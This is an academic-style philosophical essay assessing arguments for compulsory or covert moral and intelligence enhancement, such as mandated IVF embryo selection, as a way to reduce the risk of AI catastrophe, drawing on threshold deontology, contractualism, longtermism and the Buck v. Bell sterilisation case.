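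*Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) argues that human motives evolved in small groups with simple tools, when people could affect only their immediate surroundings. Today a few states can destroy the world with nuclear weapons, and this century perhaps millions of people will be able to do so with biological weapons, nanotechnology or AI. It is also easier to harm people than to benefit them. Anyone with a car can kill several people by driving into a crowd, but few drivers ever get the chance to save as many. The worst harm, which Persson and Savulescu call "ultimate harm", would make worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever.

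Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to cause ultimate harm, a population of billions will include some, and they are the least likely to volunteer for moral improvement. Persson and Savulescu therefore wrote in 2008 that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water". Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, reports that they defended this view in 2013 and later moved away from it. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, report that by 2016 Persson and Savulescu no longer advocated compulsion but had not rejected it.

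### What the argument assumes

The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield sets out the premises in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*. His own thesis is that if the programme ought to be compulsory, it ought also to be secret. For compulsion itself, he thinks three things must be true:

- The cost of ultimate harm is indefinitely high.
- Moral bioenhancement is causally necessary to prevent it, so no alternative would work without it.
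- The method is safe and effective.

He reasons that if an intervention will actually prevent ultimate harm, no drawback of carrying it out could outweigh the benefit. He admits that these assumptions are demanding.

Persson and Savulescu argue that nobody can ensure that worthwhile life continues for ever, because someone who stops one attacker today may face another tomorrow, or an asteroid. On that view, the most anyone can do is lower the risk. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, their critic John Harris read them as wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement was infallible and mandatory. Persson and Savulescu replied that they wanted both kinds, and that moral enhancement was necessary to remove the danger but not sufficient, since careless or incompetent people could cause ultimate harm too.

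### The same premises with 10 basis points

Suppose a compulsory enhancement programme lowers the risk of AI catastrophe from 20% to 19.9%. That reduction of 10 basis points is close to the earlier estimate for having a strong method five years sooner. Out of 10,000 possible futures, humanity survives 8,000 without the programme, and 1,990 end in catastrophe despite it. The programme prevents catastrophe in the other ten, assuming it never causes one itself.

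The programme is not necessary in the 8,000 futures that go well anyway. Shulman and Thornley estimate that their $400 billion package of safety measures would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least ten basis points without forcing anybody to have a different child, which weakens the claim that the programme is necessary for the last ten basis points. A government could do both, but it would then have to weigh how much compulsion adds against its drawbacks. That is a more ordinary policy question than whether humanity can survive without compulsion.

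The programme is also not sufficient to prevent catastrophe. Crutchfield recognises that this matters, because if catastrophe happens anyway, people will have suffered the compulsion for nothing. He would still favour a secret programme over an open one if each had a 10% chance of working. At 1% or much lower, he thinks ultimate harm may be "overdetermined" and there should be no programme at all. If a catastrophe would otherwise happen, this programme has a 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%, chance of averting it, so by his figures it should not go ahead.

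That conclusion doesn't follow. A success rate of 0.5% doesn't make catastrophe certain, and in this example it probably won't happen. Preventing it in ten futures out of 10,000 is also worth something. But a supporter can no longer tell people that the programme will save their lives, because in the other 9,990 futures it makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

The claim that nothing could outweigh the benefit depends on what "indefinitely high" means. If it means infinite, then reducing the risk by ten basis points has the same infinite value as reducing it by a billionth of a basis point, and there is no reason to prefer a programme that works well to one that hardly works. The slightest suspicion that enhancement might cause a catastrophe would also be an infinitely strong reason to ban it. If ultimate harm is only finitely bad, a reduction of ten basis points is worth a thousandth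 as much as preventing it with certainty, and other considerations can matter more than that. Counting only people alive today, the expected benefit is 8.3 million lives, which is enormous but can still be outweighed.

Crutchfield seems to accept some limit, since he thinks a 50% chance of ultimate harm would be enough to trigger a compulsory programme but a 0.1% chance would not. These figures are for the baseline risk, not the reduction. However, a perfect programme that faced a 0.1% baseline would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, as much as the programme that takes it from 20% to 19.9%. Anyone who agrees with him that the perfect programme would not justify compulsion has to explain why the imperfect one would. The imperfect programme would leave nearly all of the 20% risk in place, even though it is natural to feel that a risk that large calls for more desperate measures.

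### Who has to take part?

The case for compulsory moral enhancement is that one unenhanced person with a deadly virus could kill everyone. A programme that misses the most dangerous people may therefore achieve very little. Partial coverage is less of a problem for a goal such as finding a new drug, where a single good chemist may be enough.

Intelligence enhancement, as a defence against AI, needs only enough brilliant people to make AI safe, and a couple who refuse it do not make anyone else's child less clever. Crutchfield argues that the people who volunteer for moral enhancement are not the ones we should worry about, but parents who volunteer for intelligence enhancement may be the ones whose children would help. The best reason for making moral enhancement compulsory therefore doesn't apply to intelligence enhancement.

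Gibson doubts that the argument for compulsion works even for moral enhancement. Once enough people are immune to a disease, it stops spreading and the unvaccinated are protected too. If each case would otherwise lead to two more, this happens when just over half the population is immune. Gibson suggests that bad behaviour spreads in a similar way, and cites research in which one person's rudeness at work affected people who had never met that person. If enough people volunteered for moral enhancement, the behaviour of those who didn't might therefore improve too.

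Rudeness in an office is very different from wanting to kill everybody. Gibson concedes that lone attackers would remain a threat for the police to deal with, and that the threshold might be too high to reach without compulsion. These concessions would defeat Gibson's case if the aim were to make ultimate harm impossible. But if the aim is to lower the risk, a voluntary programme that achieves part of the reduction is a partial success, and the benefit of compulsion is only the further reduction it brings.

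Suppose the United States required IVF and a much stronger form of embryo selection for all of its roughly 3.6 million births a year. The programme runs for 20 years, costs $15,000 per birth and lowers the risk of AI catastrophe by ten basis points. Suppose also that 30% of parents would have volunteered, and that their children account for six of those ten basis points. Their share could be that large because willing parents are more likely to encourage a scientific career, and because each extra researcher may add less than the one before. All these figures except the number of births are invented.

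| Parents | Births in 20 years | Reduction in basis points | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 21.6 million | 6 | $54 billion |
| Unwilling | 50.4 million | 4 | $189 billion |
| All | 72 million | 10 | $108 billion |

Compulsion reduces the risk by a further four basis points, at a cost of $756 billion. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost at most $40 billion per basis point on their cautious estimate, so the same money would buy a reduction of almost 19 basis points if the package could be expanded that far.

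Reducing the risk by four basis points would still save 3.3 million lives in expectation, or one for about every 15 births to unwilling parents. Vaccination mandates probably affect far more people for each life they save. So if the estimate is right, a supporter of compulsion can fairly say that the benefit is not trivial. But a vaccination takes a few minutes, and doctors have good evidence of what it does.

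### Survival at any cost

In *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* (2014), Vojin Rakić accused Persson and Savulescu of this bias. He also supports moral enhancement, but only for volunteers. With the astronomer Milan Ćirković, he argues that freedom is part of what makes people human, so taking it away already does them some existential harm. They also warn that compulsory programmes could lead to totalitarian government. Such a government could use genetic screening to suppress dissent, and new surveillance technology might make it more stable than past ones.

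Persson and Savulescu replied that nobody has unlimited free will, and that some limits, such as our aversion to hurting other people, are good for us. Rakić answered that free will has a threshold rather than degrees, and that compulsory moral enhancement would endanger it. This part of the dispute matters less for intelligence, because people with a higher IQ are as free to behave badly as anyone else. Compulsory intelligence enhancement would mainly take freedom away from parents.

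Rakić doesn't reject enhancement merely because a child can't agree to it. In *Genome Editing for Involuntary Moral Enhancement* (Rakić, 2019), he calls editing the unborn "involuntary" rather than compulsory, and suggests combining it with voluntary enhancement of other people.

His charge of bias is much stronger against a programme that reduces existential risk by ten basis points than against one that is certain to save humanity. A permanent totalitarian government could destroy humanity's prospects as surely as extinction would. If compulsory enhancement had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to one, it would add about as much existential risk as it removed. Nobody knows whether the chance is that high, but the figure is no more speculative than the ten basis points. Someone who would accept any sacrifice to survive is considering only one of the ways humanity could lose its future.

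Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, agree that restricting freedom is bad in itself and that only preventing something worse can justify it. They defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anybody about to commit murder, torture or rape. They consider it justified because it would prevent these acts and leave people free in every other way. Every intervention by the machine would prevent an atrocity, but compulsory enhancement can't be that selective. In the American example, it would override the wishes of parents in 50 million births to change the outcome in four futures out of 10,000.

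In *'My child will never initiate ultimate harm'*, Tonkens (2015) argues that prospective parents are justified in not assuming that their child will be morally depraved, and that this is one of the main reasons not to pursue genetic moral enhancement before birth. Such parents have good odds of being right. If a thousand of the people now alive would destroy the world given the chance, the probability that any one child is among them is about 1 in 8 million. Parents asked to produce an alignment researcher could reason similarly. If a thousand of the 72 million American children did the decisive work, each child would have a 1 in 72,000 chance of being one of them.

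Tonkens's argument isn't enough to defeat the case for compulsion. Most drivers can be confident that they won't kill anyone today, but they still have to pass a driving test, because the state has to consider all drivers together. The argument does show that reducing the risk of catastrophe gives an individual couple very little reason to take part. They have a better reason to enhance their child's intelligence than its morals, since greater intelligence may benefit the child, but parents who are moved by that reason will volunteer.

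### A large benefit at a small cost

Savulescu has since offered a more modest test in *Mandatory Morality*. He allows coercion when it greatly benefits others and only slightly burdens the person coerced, which he calls an easy rescue. He thinks compulsory moral enhancement might pass this test if it took away only the freedom to kill large numbers of innocent people.

Savulescu (2020), in *Good reasons to vaccinate*, argues that there is a strong case for making COVID-19 vaccination mandatory if the threat is grave, the vaccine is safe and effective, the mandate has a better balance of costs and benefits than the alternatives, and the coercion is proportionate. A measure can meet these conditions without being the only way to prevent a disaster. The law requires seat belts, for example, although they only halve the chance of dying in a car accident. The case for compulsory enhancement therefore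 survives best when it rests on these conditions, because they don't require complete prevention.

The result depends on what limits the burden one person can be required to bear. Savulescu distinguishes a relative view from an absolute one. On the relative view, which he attributes to Peter Singer, any personal burden can be acceptable if the benefit to others is proportionately larger. A person could even be made to die to save many others. On the absolute view, there is a limit to what anyone can be required to bear, whatever the benefit.

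Someone who holds the relative view might accept compulsory IVF in exchange for 3.3 million expected lives. On the absolute view, weeks of hormone injections followed by surgery presumably exceed the burden the state may impose, whether the programme reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points or 10. Savulescu says we can agree that the state may impose small risks for large social benefits without choosing between the two views. That principle is enough to justify requiring seat belts, but not IVF.

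The weaker rule, which would only require couples already using IVF to transfer the highest-scoring embryo, is a harder case. Some couples would have a strong reason to prefer another embryo, such as its lower risk of a disease that runs in the family. The rule would also achieve little. About one American birth in 40 comes from IVF, so if the benefit were proportional to the number of births, the rule would lower the risk by 0.25 basis points rather than 10.

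Savulescu also holds that extra coercion must be proportionate to what it gains over the next best option. In the American example, that gain is four basis points, not ten. When a vaccine's risks are uncertain, he thinks it may be better to pay people to take it than to force them. Payment seems even better suited to enhancement, which doesn't need everyone to take part, but paying only for high IQ scores would bring back the worry about eugenics.

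### Would it pass as a public health measure?

Crutchfield argues that a compulsory programme should be judged by the ethics of public health, as vaccination and quarantine are. He lists five usual conditions for restricting people's liberty: the measure must be effective, necessary, proportionate and the least restrictive way to achieve its aim, and officials must justify it publicly.

Effectiveness is the hardest to establish. Researchers test a vaccine by comparing people who receive it with people who don't. A similar trial of an enhancement programme would need about five million Earths, half with the programme and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in extinction risk from 20% to 19.9%. Instead, we have to rely on a chain of estimates, and we don't know whether the final effect of enhancement is good or bad. Nicholas Agar raises a similar worry about moral enhancement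 in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, where he argues that biomedical attempts to improve people's motives significantly will almost inevitably make their morals worse in some ways.

According to *Spoonful of honey or a gallon of vinegar*, a paper on vaccinating healthcare workers, coercive measures should address serious risks, not "speculative, theoretical or remote" ones. The risk from AI may well be serious enough, but the programme's effect on that risk is speculative. Regulators would be very unlikely to approve a vaccine on similar evidence.

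If many parents would volunteer for a programme, it is also hard to show that compulsion is necessary or the least restrictive means. *Vaccination ethics* notes that the principle of the least restrictive alternative favours incentives over compulsion, though the evidence on whether incentives raise vaccination rates is mixed. Savulescu considers the principle very weak, because it only breaks ties between equally useful policies. A government that wanted all ten basis points of risk reduction could therefore argue that payments would not achieve them. Proportionality would still require it to show that the last few basis points were worth the force needed to get them.

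Crutchfield's own proposal is the hardest to justify to the public. He suggests delivering moral enhancement secretly, through the water supply or along with vaccines. He argues that fewer people would escape it, nobody would suffer from knowing about it, and the state would need no fines or prisons to enforce it. He accepts that the programme would not be transparent and that its discovery could destabilise society, but he thinks the dishonesty is like a little white lie compared with the risk of ultimate harm.

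The lie matters much more if enhancement reduces the risk of catastrophe by only ten basis points. Suppose there were a 50% chance that the public would find out, and that the scandal would raise the risk by 20 basis points, perhaps by destroying the trust a government needs to enforce a ban on dangerous AI. The expected harm would then cancel the whole benefit. A clinic could secretly choose which embryo to transfer, though nobody could make a woman undergo IVF without her knowledge.

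The pandemic shows how demanding such conditions can be. Savulescu recalls in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that his own four conditions justified compulsory COVID-19 vaccination only for people over about 65, because the disease mainly killed the elderly and the vaccines were poor at preventing transmission. Italy and Greece fined older people who refused vaccination. COVID-19 had killed more than a million people by September 2020, and manufacturers had tested the vaccines in clinical trials. Compulsory enhancement might have more lives at stake in expectation, but it would impose far more on each person, based on far weaker evidence.

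### From vaccination to sterilisation

In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine for Henning Jacobson, who had refused vaccination during a smallpox outbreak in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1927, in *Buck v. Bell*, the court relied on that decision to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck against her will. State officials had classified her, her mother and her baby daughter as feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the eight-to-one majority that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes".

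Holmes expected sterilisation to prevent the births of people who would turn to crime or be unable to support themselves. It would also allow women like Buck to leave the state institution. He argued that because the nation sometimes calls on its best citizens to die for it, it could ask for a smaller sacrifice from people he considered a burden.

Vaccination protected Jacobson's neighbours from a disease that was already spreading, and he could refuse it and pay the fine. Buck had no right to refuse sterilisation, which was permanent. The evidence against her was also poor. Her school record was ordinary, her daughter later made the honour roll, and Buck later said that the pregnancy that led to her confinement resulted from rape. Harry Laughlin, the leading eugenicist who gave evidence about the family's heredity, had never met them. Buck's own lawyer supported sterilisation and was a former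 director of the institution that confined her. American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people.

The benefit would have been only partial even if the eugenicists had been right about heredity. Many of them believed that feeble-mindedness was a simple recessive trait, which a child inherits only by receiving the same gene from both parents. If it had affected 100 people in every 10,000, sterilising all of them before they had children would have reduced the number only to 83 in the next generation, because healthy carriers would have had most copies of the gene. Reaching 10 in 10,000 would have taken 22 generations.

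The case shows how the analogy with vaccination can be misused. It doesn't show that vaccination mandates are wrong, or that compulsory enhancement would lead to sterilisation. Virginia was not trying to prevent human extinction, and an enhancement programme would need people to have children, although a ban on natural conception would leave some couples childless when IVF failed. Savulescu also compares vaccination with wartime conscription, but he requires good evidence that the measure is safe and effective. Applying that condition honestly would have saved Carrie Buck, but Virginia had experts who were ready to say that sterilisation worked. A court could at least have checked whether Buck and her daughter were feeble-minded. It would have no way to check an expert's testimony that compulsory enhancement would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten basis points.

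## Can a small reduction in everyone's risk outweigh a person's right?

A surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy visitor and transplanting the organs. *Duty and Doubt* uses a similar case to introduce deontology, the family of moral views on which some acts are wrong even when they would lead to the best outcome. Absolutists think such a killing is wrong however many people it would save. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, writes that few deontologists are still so strict. A common alternative is threshold deontology, the view that rights outweigh ordinary gains but can be overridden to prevent a large enough harm. On this view, killing the visitor would be wrong if it saved five people but might be permissible if it saved a million.

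The surgeon knows that the organs will save five people. An enhancement programme only changes the probability of catastrophe, so it is harder to say whether its benefit reaches the threshold. Suppose a government forces 100,000 women to have a child by IVF, using a strong method of enhancement, and this lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that a woman's right to refuse gives way if infringing it saves at least 1,000 lives. These numbers are invented, but the world population is 8.3 billion.

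| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 8.3 billion × 0.001 | 8.3 million |
| Expected lives saved per infringement | 8.3 million / 100,000 | 83 |
| Fall in each living person's risk of death | 10 basis points | 1 in 1,000 |
| Contribution of a single infringement to that fall | 0.001 / 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

A threshold of 1,000 lives makes this a very strong right, given that the women survive. Someone who set the threshold at 50 would consider an expected 83 lives enough to outweigh it.

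### Expected lives or actual lives

If the threshold counts expected lives, the right is not outweighed, because 83 is far short of 1,000. To outweigh it, the programme would have to save 100 million lives in expectation, which means lowering the risk by about 120 basis points. TsviBT guesses that getting strong enhancement ten years sooner would lower the risk by 100 basis points, which would still not be enough.

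But 83 people saved per woman is an average, and no possible outcome matches it. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the programme makes no difference to whether humanity survives. In the remaining case, it saves all 8.3 billion people, or 83,000 for each woman. If the threshold for overriding the right counts the lives saved in that case, it is easily met.

This second way of counting has two serious faults. It ignores how unlikely success is, so a programme with a 1 in a trillion chance of saving humanity would pass as easily as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Its result also depends on whether we consider the women together or one at a time. One woman's part in the programme has a 1 in 100 million chance of making the difference, and if it does, a single infringement saves 8.3 billion people. Considering the women one at a time therefore raises the number of people saved per infringement from 83,000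 to 8.3 billion, although the expected number is 83 either way.

A stricter rule would let the right give way only if the programme will probably save enough lives. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* gives an argument for setting the threshold at 50%. He imagines having tickets to a big game and a vague memory of promising to help a friend paint her house. Suppose breaking a promise is worse than missing any amount of fun, and keeping one is better than having any amount of fun. Tarsney compares the options by asking, for each level of moral value, which is more likely to reach at least that level. If the chance that he made the promise is 50% or more, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level, and more likely to reach some. It would then be hard to find any reason to choose the game.

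Tarsney's argument is about absolute duties, but a threshold deontologist could use it too. Judged by its results, forcing the women would be justified if it saved humanity and unjustified if it saved nobody. There is a 99.9% chance that it would be unjustified, so by his test the government should leave the women alone.

But the same rule would forbid many sensible infringements. Firefighters who think there is a 10% chance that someone is trapped in a burning flat should break down the door, even though they will probably damage a stranger's property for nothing, because a 10% chance of saving a life is worth more than a door. For grave wrongs, the 50% line is too lax. Tarsney concedes that a judge shouldn't punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Both the probability of a wrong and its seriousness seem to matter, and he recognises that combining them leads towards expected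 value, which he thinks gives up much of what makes deontology distinctive.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) recommends combining them anyway. If an infringement that is sure to happen counts as much as the loss of *W* lives, then an infringement with probability *p* counts as much as the loss of *p* × *W* lives. In the example, the 100,000 infringements are sure to happen and *W* is 1,000, so they count as much as the loss of 100 million lives, against an expected benefit of 8.3 million lives.

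Huemer's rule can give strange results if *W* is enormous. In *Another thought on consequentializing*, Pruss (2022) imagines a constraint strong enough to hold even against saving a million lives. Someone can save 10,000 people by an act that seems harmless, but has heard that a few morally sensitive people think it breaks the constraint. If the person gives them a 1% chance of being right, this slight doubt cancels the reason for saving the 10,000, because 1% of a million lives is 10,000. With a threshold of 1,000 lives, the same doubt would count for only ten lives. Expected lives are therefore a more plausible measure for people with moderate thresholds than for people whose thresholds are so high that they are effectively absolutists.

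### When each act passes and the whole programme fails

The programme is certain to infringe the women's rights, but its benefit is uncertain. Philosophers who write about rights and risk more often consider acts that might violate a right, such as using an editing method that could injure the child.

Huemer describes three answers an absolutist could give. The first is to forbid any act with the slightest chance of violating the right, but nearly every act has some chance of breaking, say, a forgotten promise. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to violate it, but almost nothing is certain, so the right would protect nobody. The third is to set a limit, such as 10%, and forbid any act with a higher chance.

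Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against the third answer with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. In the version that Tarsney discusses, shooting is right if the skier means to kill and absolutely forbidden if the skier is innocent and hasn't noticed the danger. Suppose each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent and the limit on that chance is 10%. You may shoot either one, but if you shoot both, the chance that at least one was innocent is 17%, so it seems that you may not.

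An enhancement programme could have the same problem. Suppose an editing method has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring a child, and the highest permitted risk is 1 in 100. A clinic may then treat any one family. But if it treats 100,000 families, it will injure about 100 children and is practically certain to injure at least one, so the limit forbids the programme as a whole even though it allows every birth in it.

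One response is to add up all the risks and forbid the programme. Huemer points out that this would also rule out criminal courts. However strong the evidence they require, courts that try millions of people will almost certainly punish an innocent person. If each jury instead added up only the risks from its own convictions, a jury that had already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent might need stronger evidence in its next trial than a new jury would.

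Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that the problem disappears if a constraint is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. No child in the programme faces a risk above 1 in 1,000, and no child's objection grows stronger because the clinic treats many others. This answer is attractive and close to how doctors think about the risks of an operation.

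Huemer argues that a limit on the risk to each person has absurd results when many people are in danger. He imagines a soldier who can end a war in three ways. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, who are either all innocent (a 10% chance) or all combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10% per person would allow the soldier to destroy the city but not to shoot the brother.

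Tarsney would instead judge each choice separately. He thinks shooting both skiers is two choices, even for a marksman who can do it with one bullet. But if the marksman could only shoot both or neither, he would have just one choice to make, and shooting both would be forbidden. So whether he may shoot both with one bullet depends on whether he could have used two, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

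He accepts this implication because he thinks absolutists must accept one at least as bad. He begins with someone who takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. Next, a thousand people each do the same. Then one person does it a thousand times, then takes all thousand risks at once, then does so by pressing a single button. Through small steps like these, he arrives at killing ten innocent people, whose names the killer knows, to save 10,000. An absolutist has to stop somewhere, but none of the steps looks like a good place to do so. A threshold deontologist can accept the conclusion because it saves 1,000 people for each one killed.

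Counting expected lives avoids the problem because they can be added. If each infringement saves 83 expected lives and the threshold is 1,000 per infringement, any number of infringements will fall short in the same proportion. Some philosophers think stricter theories can also cope with risk. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that a theory can give some moral considerations absolute priority and still offer satisfactory guidance. Adding expected lives is still the simplest solution, but the next objection is that adding them is a mistake.

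### One person's complaint against another's

An unconscious man is lying on a railway track. A bystander can stop the train, which will make all its passengers late, or let it kill him. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses this case to show why many philosophers distrust adding up benefits across people. The bystander must stop the train however many passengers it carries, because nobody suffers the combined delay. Each passenger suffers only their own delay, which is trivial next to the man's death.

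The 8.3 million expected lives are also a total across people. Philosophers who reject such totals compare the strongest complaint any individual has against each option. When the options involve risk, they have to decide whether to compare people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or what people end up with (ex post).

*Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran, 2022) illustrates the difference between comparing claims ex ante and ex post with an example about five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five. Five other people need one dose each as a vaccine, and exactly one of them will otherwise catch the disease, though nobody knows which. Ex ante, Bernard has the strongest claim, because he faces almost certain death without the medicine while each of the others faces a one in five risk. Ex post, somebody will die whoever gets the doses, and that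 person's complaint is equally strong in either case.

In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach, on which we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, measured by what each person can expect beforehand. This approach lets a society accept air travel or vaccination despite rare deaths, because each person's risk is small and each person benefits.

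In the example, each of the 100,000 women is certain to undergo weeks of injections, surgery and a pregnancy she didn't choose. Everyone, including the women, gets a 1 in 1,000 reduction in the risk of death, which is worth $7,000 per person at the earlier figure of $7 million per life. Hardly anyone would think $7,000 made up for a forced pregnancy, so the women have the strongest complaint and the programme is wrong.

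If a single woman asks for an exemption, her case is even stronger. Exempting her would raise everyone else's risk by 1 in 100 million, roughly the risk of dying while driving one mile on American roads. But if all the women used this argument, there would be no programme.

However, the government could avoid the ex ante objection by choosing the 100,000 women by lot from 100 million who are eligible. Before the draw, each woman would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a forced pregnancy, and the programme would reduce her chance of dying in a catastrophe by the same amount. If she thinks death is worse than a forced pregnancy, the programme improves her prospects, so she has no complaint at that stage, but the 100,000 women chosen would have a very strong complaint after the draw.

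It is hard to believe that a lottery could make so much difference to whether the programme is wrong. In Huemer's war case, too, choosing the city at random does not help its inhabitants. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante approach has implications so hard to accept that contractualists should judge ex post instead. But countries have drafted soldiers by lottery, and people generally regard that as fairer than picking them by name. A lottery can be a fair way to share a burden that the state is entitled to impose, but that does not settle whether the state is entitled to impose this one. People who have good odds before a draw have not thereby agreed to take part.

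John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante approach fits common intuitions in many cases where saving the most people conflicts with helping those at greatest risk, but that fitting all such intuitions might be impossible.

### Everyone dies or nobody does

Judging ex post directs attention to the people who would die, but Curran argues that this doesn't help the programme, because an AI catastrophe would probably kill everyone or no one.

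In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Or he can fund AI security research that will halve the risk of a fatal catastrophe for a country of 100 million people, from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation. If each citizen faced a separate risk, as with a rare illness, Arthur could expect choosing the patients to result in about 50 more citizens dying. But the citizens share a single risk, so either all 100 million die or nobody does, and the research has only a 1 in 2 million chance of saving them.

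Ex post complaints must be discounted by how unlikely the harm is. Otherwise, the slight chance of a plane crashing on an islander would be enough to ban a flight path. Curran therefore discounts each citizen's complaint by 99.99995% but barely discounts the ten patients' complaints, so Arthur should help the patients.

The same reasoning applies to the 100,000 women. If 8.3 billion people each faced a separate risk of death, a reduction of 10 basis points would almost certainly save about 8.3 million of them. Each of those people could say they would have died without the programme, which is a stronger complaint than any of the women's. Extinction risk is shared, so each person's complaint of death shrinks to a thousandth of its full strength, and the verdict changes even though the expected number of lives saved is the same.

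Curran defends this result, though it may sound like a good argument against judging ex post. Curran argues that if the risks were separate, Arthur could truthfully tell the ten patients that he expected to save 50 other people. With a shared risk, he is almost certain that letting the patients die would save nobody. A government would have a similar problem justifying itself to the women, since in 999 cases out of 1,000 they would have gone through the pregnancy for nothing.

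Many opponents of adding up benefits make an exception when the competing harms are close enough in size. They might let one person die to save enough others from losing their legs, but not to prevent any number of headaches. For Curran, a smaller harm counts against a larger one if a person may avoid suffering the smaller harm even when that means letting a stranger suffer the larger one. Someone who sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road must cross to help, despite a tiny risk of being run over, so by this test tiny risks of death don't count against a probable death.

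Arthur's citizens fail this test, but the people in the enhancement example might pass it. Their risk of death falls by 1 in 1,000, which is 2,000 times the reduction for Arthur's citizens. Most of us would be allowed to refuse a 1 in 1,000 risk of death even if accepting it would spare a stranger a forced pregnancy. If so, 8.3 billion such claims count and may be added together, and they would probably outweigh the complaints of 100,000 women. The result is the opposite if we consider exempting one woman at a time, because each exemption adds a risk of only 1 in 100 million per person, which nobody may refuse to bear to spare her. Curran's test therefore doesn't settle the matter until we decide whether to apply it to the whole programme or to each infringement.

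Lazar is more willing to add up small risks. One of his conditions for a good theory is that many low risks can outweigh a few high ones when the harms are similarly serious. The theory should be able to favour removing a 1 in 10 million risk of death from each of more than 5 million people over removing a 50% risk of death from one man. By that standard, Arthur should probably fund the research.

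Curran and Lazar both discuss whom to help. Arthur doesn't harm the ten patients if he spends his money elsewhere, whereas the government forces the women to undergo something. Deontologists generally think harming somebody takes more justification than failing to help. So if a 1 in 1,000 reduction in everyone's risk is too weak a reason for a philanthropist to fund it over the alternative, it can't justify compulsion. Even if it is a strong enough reason for that, compulsion still needs a further argument.

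*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers another approach, which discounts complaints only for objective chance and not for our ignorance. A coin toss is roughly a matter of objective chance, but whether a finished bridge will hold is not, even if nobody has checked. Much of the uncertainty about enhancement is like uncertainty about the bridge. Enhanced researchers either could solve alignment or they couldn't, and the 1 in 1,000 mostly reflects our ignorance about which is true. On this view, that ignorance doesn't justify discounting people's complaints to a thousandth of their strength, but we also wouldn't know how strong the complaints were.

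### Can the stakes be high enough?

Supporters of compulsion can reply more simply that human extinction is too important for ordinary rights to matter. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the best-known argument of this general type in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, though they don't defend compulsory enhancement. According to Thornley's summary of the paper, their thesis is that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They defend this as a claim about both how good our actions are and what we should do.

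To get from the first claim to the second, they need to account for rights and other moral limits. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen discusses a version of their argument in which these limits tend to become insignificant when enough value is at stake, so people ought to do whatever is best. The future could contain so many people that the stakes would nearly always be high enough.

The next table applies the earlier estimates of what a basis point is worth to the 100,000 women.

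| Who counts, and how risky the future is | Expected lives per infringement | Fall in risk needed to reach 1,000 lives, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 83 | 120 |
| All generations, 20% risk in every century | 690 | 14 |
| 20% risk for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 2,700 | 3.7 |
| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.1% | 110,000 | 0.09 |
| Bostrom's cautious assumptions | 100 million | 0.0001 |

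If future generations count, whether the women's right holds depends mostly on a guess about how dangerous the 23rd century will be. On Bostrom's assumptions, forcing one woman would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by a billionth of a basis point, so the right would have almost no force. Even if it took a billion lives to override the right, instead of 1,000, a thousandth of a basis point would be enough. Any official with a theory about human survival could claim a reduction that small, and nobody could disprove it.

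A threshold deontologist can avoid this by counting only people whom the catastrophe would kill, since they would lose lives they had, while people who are never born have no complaint. People who have not been born yet would still count if they were alive when the catastrophe happened. If 11 billion people were alive then, the expected benefit would rise from 83 to 110 lives per infringement. This way of counting leaves open how much we should do voluntarily for future generations, but it gives up the idea that one measure of value can decide both what is best and when rights may be infringed.

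Greaves and MacAskill also state a narrower version of their principle, quoted in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, that applies only where there are "no serious side-constraints", meaning no weighty rights or duties that limit how people may pursue good results. A forced pregnancy violates such a constraint, so this version does not support the programme. The essay calls the principle extremely modest and points out that moderate deontologists allow high enough stakes to override even the most serious constraints. That is true, but it leaves open how high the stakes must be and whether a small probability of something enormous is enough.

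Mogensen thinks there are strong grounds for rejecting the broader version. *Staking our future* also appeals to the non-identity problem, since many attempts to improve the far future would change who exists in it. It argues that even if the best actions are those that most improve the far future, we may have no duty to choose them. Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, attributes the conflict between longtermism and views that restrict how benefits can be added up to the same principle. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against those views directly, because attempts to accommodate them fail.

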